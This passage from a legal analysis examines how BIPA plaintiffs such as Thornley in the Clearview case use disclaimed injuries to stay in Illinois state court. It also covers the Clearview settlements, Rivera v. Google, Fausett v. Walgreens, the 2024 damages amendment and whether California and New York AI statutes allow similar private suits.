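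Clearview argued that selling someone's data injures that person just as collecting or keeping it does. Wood accepted that a plaintiff might show this with allegations that Thornley had not made. The plaintiff could say that the sale had deprived her of the chance to profit from her own data, or that it had worsened the original loss of privacy by spreading the data to more people. She might even say that scraping somehow raises the cost of using social media.

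Without allegations of individual harm, Wood thought, section 15(c) was just a rule against trading in biometric data. Removing the profit removes much of the incentive to collect the data. She compared the section to federal rules that let people possess the feathers of certain protected birds but not sell them. On that view, Clearview owed its duty to the public at large, like the duty to publish a retention policy in *Bryant*, and breaking it did not injure Thornley in particular.

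The comparison with feathers is the weaker part of the opinion. The rules on feathers protect birds, whereas section 15(c) forbids profiting from "a person's or a customer's" biometric data, and the person the data comes from has an obvious stake that the rest of the public lacks. Wood limited the point to cases in which the plaintiff asserts no particular injury from the sale, so the result depends mostly on the plaintiffs' disclaimer of injury. The decision therefore gives little help to a defendant who wants a federal court to throw out a section 15(c) claim by someone who describes an injury.

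*Standard Fire Insurance Co. v. Knowles*, a 2013 U.S. Supreme Court decision, remained a possible obstacle. A policyholder in Arkansas had sued an insurer for underpaying him and hundreds or possibly thousands of others. To stay below CAFA's threshold, he promised that the class would not seek more than $5 million. The Court held that the promise could not defeat removal, because a plaintiff cannot bind other people before a judge certifies the class.

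Wood considered whether Thornley was doing the same thing as Knowles in a different way, and concluded that she was not. Knowles had tried to limit what the members of his class could recover, whereas Thornley admitted that more than $5 million was at stake and only proposed a smaller class. People outside that class lost nothing, and could sue Clearview themselves or join one of the broader class actions already pending. Wood acknowledged that the plaintiffs had drafted their complaint "to steer clear of federal court", but plaintiffs may generally do that, for instance by leaving out a federal claim and relying on state law alone.

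### Hamilton's concurrence and the planned petition

Judge Hamilton joined all of Wood's opinion and wrote separately, stressing that the plaintiffs' choices had determined the result. He suggested that a person might also have standing under section 15(c) if she agreed to let a non-profit research project use her data and then found that the data had been sold. That injury would resemble those in old claims for appropriating someone's likeness or for unjust enrichment. He also thought that when a court itself doubts a plaintiff's standing, fairness requires giving her a chance to say more about her injury.

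Most of Hamilton's concurrence concerned other cases, in which the Seventh Circuit had recently refused to hear a series of claims under federal consumer laws, mainly the one on debt collection, because the plaintiffs had suffered only intangible harm. He could not find "a consistently predictable rule or standard" that reconciled these rulings with the BIPA cases. He believed several of them took *Spokeo* too far, since the only harmless violation the Supreme Court had described there was a wrong zip code. He warned that if Congress wrote its own version of BIPA, such rulings would make it hard to let individuals enforce it, and Congress would have to rely on federal agencies. He hoped the Supreme Court would return to the subject. It did so five months later in *TransUnion*, but moved in the opposite direction from the one he wanted.

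After the Seventh Circuit refused on February 16, 2021 to rehear the case, Clearview asked it to delay the remand while the company petitioned the Supreme Court. Clearview planned to ask when the violation of a statute "necessarily" causes a concrete injury, and it cited Hamilton's concurrence as proof that the lower courts needed guidance. It added that *TransUnion* was already before the justices and might affect the answer. The *TransUnion* decision would probably have hurt Clearview's petition, since the majority refused to treat a violation of a statute as an injury in itself.

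Law360's *Melissa Thornley, et al v. Clearview AI, Inc*, a timeline of the appeal, records the company's plan in February 2021 but no petition after it. Searches found no filed petition and no later result in the Cook County case. *Thornley* is good evidence that plaintiffs can plead their way back to state court, but no known judgment or payment shows what this group gained by doing so.

### What the tactic costs

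To get back to Cook County, the plaintiffs gave up their section 15(b) claim, which was probably their best. Clearview had collected faces from the internet without asking anyone, so a claim about missing notice and consent would have been simple to explain to a jury. That claim might also have brought each person a second award of liquidated damages. The plaintiffs also gave up actual damages, but this mattered less because few people could prove that the sale of their face template had cost them more than the liquidated amount.

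Even the fixed statutory damages are less secure for a class that has disclaimed injury. Loevy & Loevy noted in 2024 that parties to BIPA cases were still arguing over whether a judge must award them or has discretion to withhold them. A judge with that discretion might well question whether people who say they suffered no harm need the money. Clearview had already used the disclaimer against the plaintiffs in a small way, arguing in its motion that a delay could not hurt them much because they alleged no continuing harm.

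If the plaintiffs amend their complaint in state court to describe a concrete injury, the defendant can remove the case again. Wood said this expressly, although she declined to predict whether a third removal would succeed. Under *Collier*, the defendant also has 30 days to act once it receives any paper that "affirmatively and unambiguously" shows that the case has become removable, which could include an answer given during the exchange of evidence. To stay in state court, Thornley's lawyers would therefore have had to avoid evidence of harm that most plaintiffs' lawyers would want.

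Wood's answer to the worry about absent people is that outsiders remain free to sue. That is sound, but it does not address the people inside the class. Many of them could have claimed under section 15(b) for the scraping, and the disclaimer did not take that claim away. However, class settlements often release unpleaded claims that arise from the same facts, as Hamilton observed in the 2026 case, so a settlement over the sale of the data might extinguish the claims over its collection.

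Class members can usually opt out of a settlement, but only if they hear about it. Clearview does not know whose faces are in its database, so Loevy & Loevy had to publicize the federal settlement mainly through online advertising. A Cook County settlement would have presented the same difficulty.

The 2026 decision took this kind of conflict seriously. Hamilton set aside the federal settlement because nobody had represented only the class members who stood to receive the smallest share. He was applying the federal rule on class actions, which does not govern a case in Cook County, and the conflict there would have been different. Still, class representatives owe absent members a duty of loyalty under that rule, and choosing a court by leaving out their best claim is hard to defend unless any settlement preserves that claim. The tactic is easier to justify for a single plaintiff, who gives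 up only her own claims.

### The same company in federal court

The other Clearview suits proceeded together in federal court. In August 2020 the company asked for the federal cases to be combined, preferably in New York, but a panel of judges sent them to Coleman in Chicago as a multidistrict litigation, in which one judge handles related cases from several districts until trial. Loevy & Loevy's 2024 list of the consolidated suits does not include Thornley's. The plaintiffs in the combined case brought a wide range of BIPA claims, including one over consent, and added claims under California, Virginia and New York law.

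Clearview now reversed its position on standing. In *Thornley* it had argued that selling access to someone's biometric data injures that person. In the combined case it argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no real injury, such as identity theft, and so could not bring their claims under the three other states' laws. Coleman (2022) rejected that argument on February 14, 2022, in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*. She held that disclosing the plaintiffs' private information without their consent had harmed their privacy, and that taking it was also a concrete harm because someone might misuse it at any time.

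Her point about future misuse is doubtful, because *TransUnion* does not allow damages for a mere risk. The point about disclosure is better, since *TransUnion* lists the disclosure of private information among the intangible harms that can count as concrete. But Clearview's customers receive photographs that were already public, and never see the templates. The plaintiffs' best reply is that the search reveals that a stranger on a security camera is the same person as someone on Facebook, which the photographs alone did not reveal.

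Clearview asked Coleman to reconsider, relying on *Thornley* and *TransUnion*, and she refused on July 25, 2022. She wrote that *Thornley* was different because those plaintiffs "purposely brought bare BIPA claims with no allegations of injuries", according to Law Street Media's *Court Clarifies But Declines to Reconsider Dismissal Order in Clearview AI MDL*. Clearview also argued that under *TransUnion*, a privacy violation injures people only if their information reaches a third party. Coleman answered that the Supreme Court had imposed that condition because it was comparing the false credit reports to defamation, whereas the Seventh Circuit compares BIPA violations to invasions of privacy. So the same judge sent one case against Clearview back to state court and kept another, mainly because of what the plaintiffs chose to allege.

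Coleman's February ruling also addressed the question that Thornley's case would have raised in Cook County. Clearview argued that section 15(c) forbids selling biometric data but not running a business that uses it. Coleman rejected this, reasoning that the company profits from people's data whenever a customer pays to search a database that contains it. She was deciding only whether the complaint could proceed, and her reading of the Illinois statute would not have bound a state judge.

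## What the state-court route has won and where it stops

On May 28, 2020, a day after Melissa Thornley filed her second complaint, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and five Illinois organisations sued Clearview in the same Cook County court. They obtained a permanent injunction two years later. The federal class action began four months before their suit and has so far produced neither an injunction nor a payment to class members.

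### The ACLU's injunction

The plaintiffs included groups that work with sex workers and with survivors of domestic and sexual violence, for whom being recognized by a stranger can be dangerous. According to the ACLU, they wanted a judge to make Clearview delete the face templates it had taken from Illinois residents without consent, and to stop it from taking more unless it followed BIPA's consent rules. They did not ask for damages.

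Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson refused to dismiss the case in August 2021. Clearview then filed a counterclaim under the part of BIPA that exempts government contractors, and the parties settled in May 2022 without a trial. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) permanently bars the company from giving private businesses or individuals anywhere in the country paid or free access to its database. The ban does not cover access that BIPA exempts or that meets the requirements of section 15.

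For five years, until May 11, 2027, Clearview also may not serve Illinois state and local agencies, including the police, or any private entity in Illinois, even one that BIPA exempts. The settlement required an opt-out programme for Illinois residents.

The plaintiffs did not get the deletion they had asked for, or an end to the scraping. Clearview admitted no wrongdoing and may still sell to federal agencies and to police in other states. The permanent ban on private access lapses if a change in the law would allow such access. The ban's practical effect is hard to measure because Clearview may have given up its private customers before the settlement. Hamilton wrote that the company has served only government agencies and their contractors since the settlement "at the latest".

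It is also unclear how much the looser Illinois rules on standing helped the plaintiffs. They sued over the capture of faces, which the Seventh Circuit had just recognised in *Bryant* as a concrete injury. A federal court might still have asked how Clearview had injured the organisations or their members, but no judge had to decide that. A lawsuit against Google is better evidence that the choice of court can matter.

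### Google in two courts

Google Photos computes face templates to group pictures of the same person. Joseph Weiss used the service. Lindabeth Rivera did not, but a friend uploaded at least 27 photographs of her and labelled the resulting group with her name. Both sued Google in federal court in Illinois for making and keeping templates of their faces without permission.

Trial judge Edmond Chang dismissed *Rivera v. Google, Inc.* (2018) for lack of standing. Both plaintiffs had testified that they suffered no financial, physical or emotional injury apart from feeling offended, and nobody outside Google had obtained their face templates. Chang thought the cable-company case that Sykes later distinguished in *Fox* clearly ruled out the claim over Google's keeping the templates.

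He called the claim over making the templates "a close question". The Illinois legislature's findings named only one specific injury, identity theft, and he saw no substantial risk of it here. He also did not think the old privacy torts were similar enough. He reasoned that people show their faces in public every day, so computing a template from a photograph is not a highly offensive intrusion. But he overlooked that a template can be used to find the same face elsewhere.

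Chang did not decide whether Rivera and Weiss were "aggrieved" under BIPA, because the Illinois Supreme Court was already considering that word in *Rosenbach*, where it ruled for Alexander Rosenbach within weeks. Chang's dismissal left the plaintiffs free to sue in state court. *Rivera v. Google* reappeared in an Illinois circuit court under a 2019 case number and ended in September 2022 with a $100 million settlement, which Hamilton cites.

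No other known BIPA dispute shows the difference so clearly, but its timing was unusual because *Patel* and *Bryant* soon treated collection without consent as a concrete injury. Under *Bryant*, a federal judge in Chicago would probably now let Rivera's collection claim proceed. If she filed it in state court, Google could probably remove it to federal court and keep it there.

The settlement amounts also don't show that plaintiffs get more in state court. Hamilton's list of comparable settlements includes $35 million from Snap in state court, and $92 million from TikTok and $650 million from Facebook in federal court. Class size and the defendant's wealth explain much of the variation.

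### Ten shares for Illinois, one for most of the country

The first settlement talks in the federal class action failed because Clearview did not have the money for a large immediate payment. In the second round, the plaintiffs' lawyers agreed to a payment equal to 23% of the company's value. Judge Coleman accepted an estimate that Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024, which made that 23% worth about $51.75 million.

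The class would receive that payment only if Clearview went public, merged or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake or, until September 30, 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. Clearview did not agree to change any of its practices.

All eight original class representatives rejected the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. Coleman approved the deal in March 2025. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, appealed for two class members who lived outside the four states whose laws the plaintiffs had invoked. It had argued that the deal made class members endorse the activity they were suing over, since they would gain if Clearview prospered. A bipartisan coalition of states supported the appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reported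 that the states wanted an injunction, or at least a way for everyone in the class to opt out of the database.

On July 13, 2026, Hamilton rejected the objections to the stake and to the lack of an injunction. He thought the uncertain stake was acceptable because the alternative was a substantial risk of bankruptcy, which might leave the class with nothing. He also pointed out that the ACLU had already won restrictions on private access. The Cook County order had therefore weakened the federal class's strongest argument for its own injunction.

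He threw out the settlement because of how it divided the money. Each Illinois resident would receive ten shares, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. The people entitled to one share had no representative and no lawyer negotiating only for them.

The ten-to-one ratio is a rough guide to what BIPA is worth. Clearview had treated faces from Chicago and Ohio the same way, but the Ohioan had only a claim for unjust enrichment and a request for a declaration, with no fixed damages. But nobody who would receive the smaller share had agreed to the ratio, and the mediator's affidavit did not explain how the negotiators had chosen it. Hamilton thought that BIPA claims were probably the strongest and that equal shares would have been unfair to Illinois residents, but he would not guess at the right ratio.

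Biometric Update reported that the ruling sends the parties back to negotiate, and searches found no new settlement since. If the parties propose a similar settlement, Coleman will have to examine Clearview's finances herself and consider why the original representatives refused.

### A receipt from Phoenix

In March 2019, Calley Fausett added money to a prepaid debit card at a Walgreens in Phoenix. Her receipts showed ten of the card's sixteen digits. A federal law against identity theft, the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act, lets shops print no more than the last five. Fausett sued in Lake County, Illinois, where Walgreens has its headquarters, and asked to represent about 1.6 million customers nationwide. The trial judge and the appellate court let the class go ahead, relying partly on *Rosenbach*.

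The Illinois Supreme Court reversed on November 20, 2025. The federal law makes a business that wilfully breaks the rule "liable to that consumer" for $100 to $1,000 or actual damages. But the court held that this wording does not specify who may sue, whereas BIPA gives "any person aggrieved" a right of action. Fausett therefore had to meet the common-law test, which requires a concrete injury.

Fausett could not show that the receipt had harmed her. She had kept it in a plastic bag in a filing cabinet, and could name nobody who had seen it apart from herself, the cashier and her lawyers. The court applied a rule from *Petta v. Christie Business Holdings*, which the same court had decided earlier that year, holding that a patient could not claim damages for the mere risk that someone had obtained her data from a clinic.

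The distinction from BIPA is thin, since a law that makes a shop liable to a particular consumer for a fixed sum leaves little doubt about who is supposed to collect it. The ruling still protects BIPA plaintiffs for now, because BIPA contains the words that the statute in Fausett lacked.

In paragraph 46 of the opinion, the court left open whether statutory standing also requires a concrete injury, because it had already decided that Fausett's claim fell under the common-law test. If it does, *Rosenbach* would strongly support anyone whose fingerprint a company took without consent, since the court there called that injury "real and significant". It would offer less support to someone who complains only that a company published no retention policy. Thornley's group, which disclaimed any injury, would be most at risk of losing standing.

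Walgreens also argued more broadly that Congress could not let unharmed people enforce federal law even in state court, because *TransUnion* warned that such suits would infringe on the president's power to enforce it. The appellate court replied that *TransUnion* rested on Article III, which does not bind state courts. It also accepted the consumer side's main point, that a law meant to prevent identity theft fails if customers must wait to be harmed before they can sue. The Illinois Supreme Court did not reach the argument about the president, so defendants could raise it again in other cases under federal statutes. The argument should not affect BIPA, because the president is not responsible for enforcing Illinois law.

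### One recovery per person

In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a new BIPA claim arises every time a company scans or discloses someone's data without consent. The court added that judges have discretion over damages, and that nothing in the Act suggested the legislature wanted to destroy businesses financially. The legislature then changed the rule on damages, effective August 2, 2024.

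The amendment, as set out in Wernick's *7th Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Remedy Applies Retroactively*, entitles a person to "at most, one recovery" if a company breaches section 15(b) by collecting the same biometric data from them more than once by the same method. A similar limit applies under section 15(d) to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The amendment does not mention sections 15(a), 15(c) or 15(e), so it would not limit a claim like Thornley's. But *Cothron* dealt with scans and disclosures, so a plaintiff who wanted damages for each sale would still have to persuade a judge that each one is a separate violation.

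Suppose an employer negligently scans a worker's finger 1,000 times without the required consent. At $1,000 a scan, the worker could once have claimed $1 million. Now she can recover at most $1,000 in liquidated damages for those scans.

The change also affects where she can sue. Federal courts hear an individual claim under state law if the two sides are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Before the change, the worker's claim would have passed that threshold with her 76th scan. Now it falls far short, even if the employer acted recklessly and broke several of the Act's rules.

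John Gregg sued Central Transport, a trucking company, for at least $75,000. Judge Elaine Bucklo calculated that the amended law allowed about $15,000 and dismissed the case in November 2024, Capitol News Illinois reported. Four months later she reversed herself, holding that the amendment did not apply to cases already under way, according to Paul Hastings' *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*. The case went to the Seventh Circuit with two others.

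The Seventh Circuit decided all three cases on April 1, 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Co.* It held that the amendment's limit on recovery applies to cases that were pending when the amendment took effect. Illinois courts apply procedural changes to pending cases, and they treat a change in remedies as procedural. The court had a sound basis in Illinois law, because the amendment did not change the duties in section 15. Still, "procedural" is an odd description of a change that can reduce a recovery from $1 million to $1,000, and the trial judges had considered the amendment substantive. According to Jackson Lewis' *BIPA Cases*, the plaintiffs had argued that an individual claim could be worth $7.5 million.

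Small class actions may also no longer reach CAFA's $5 million threshold. In one case in federal court in the Northern District of Illinois, the defendants argued that a class of up to 396 workers could recover at most $3.96 million, even if each received $5,000 for unlawful collection and $5,000 for unlawful disclosure. If every scan had counted separately, the same workers' claims would have passed $5 million after 13 scans each at the lower rate of $1,000 per scan.

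The amendment reduced what companies owe, which also made it harder for them to reach federal court. A suit against a small or medium-sized employer may now have to stay in state court even if the plaintiff was seriously injured. In *Clay*, the Seventh Circuit told the trial judges they might need to reconsider whether they still had jurisdiction. Jackson Lewis expects federal judges may dismiss some cases or send them back to state court.

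Those state courts may not follow *Clay*. The Seventh Circuit was only predicting what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* explains, and its ruling does not bind state judges. No Illinois appellate court had addressed the question when Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* appeared. A worker who sued before August 2024 therefore has a reason besides standing to prefer state court. Even so, Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reported that experts expect *Clay* to lower settlement values.

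Very large federal cases remain possible. Apple faces a class action over iPhone face scans with as much as $32.5 billion at stake, and the Seventh Circuit refused to hear its appeal against class certification, according to *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026).

### Whether other AI laws allow the same kind of suit

BIPA already applies to some AI products beyond face recognition. For example, it covers voiceprints, so a company whose software identifies Illinois speakers by voice needs their written consent. For other harms, whether the state-court route is available depends on whether a legislature lets people sue over the violation alone. The main AI statutes in California and New York don't allow such suits.

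| Law | Who can sue over a violation | Must a private plaintiff show further injury? |
|---|---|---|
| BIPA | "Any person aggrieved" | No, under *Rosenbach* |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | A person who suffers "injury in fact" from the violation | Yes |
| California's SB 53, on the most advanced AI models | The state attorney general, for civil penalties | Private persons cannot sue for the penalties |
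| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025 | The state attorney general | The act creates no private right to sue |

SB 243 looks most like BIPA. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to software when they might otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. A person who suffers an "injury in fact" can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. But that phrase comes from federal standing law, and a California judge could well give it the federal meaning. Someone who never saw a required notice but was not harmed as a result would then have no claim. Someone with a concrete injury could sue, but would often have standing in federal court too, so the choice of a state court would matter much less than it did for Rivera.

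California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. Neither law lets members of the public sue a developer for failing to publish its plan, so Californians and New Yorkers have to rely on their attorneys general. Such a failure resembles Compass's failure to publish a retention policy in *Bryant*, a claim that a federal court would not hear but an Illinois court could.

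New York's senate passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026, as Hamilton noted, and Congress is considering its own privacy bill. *Fausett* suggests that Congress should at least state expressly who may sue if it wants people without a concrete injury to be able to enforce such a law in Illinois. Even then, the Illinois Supreme Court would have to answer the question it left open in paragraph 46, and perhaps address Walgreens's argument about the president's powers.
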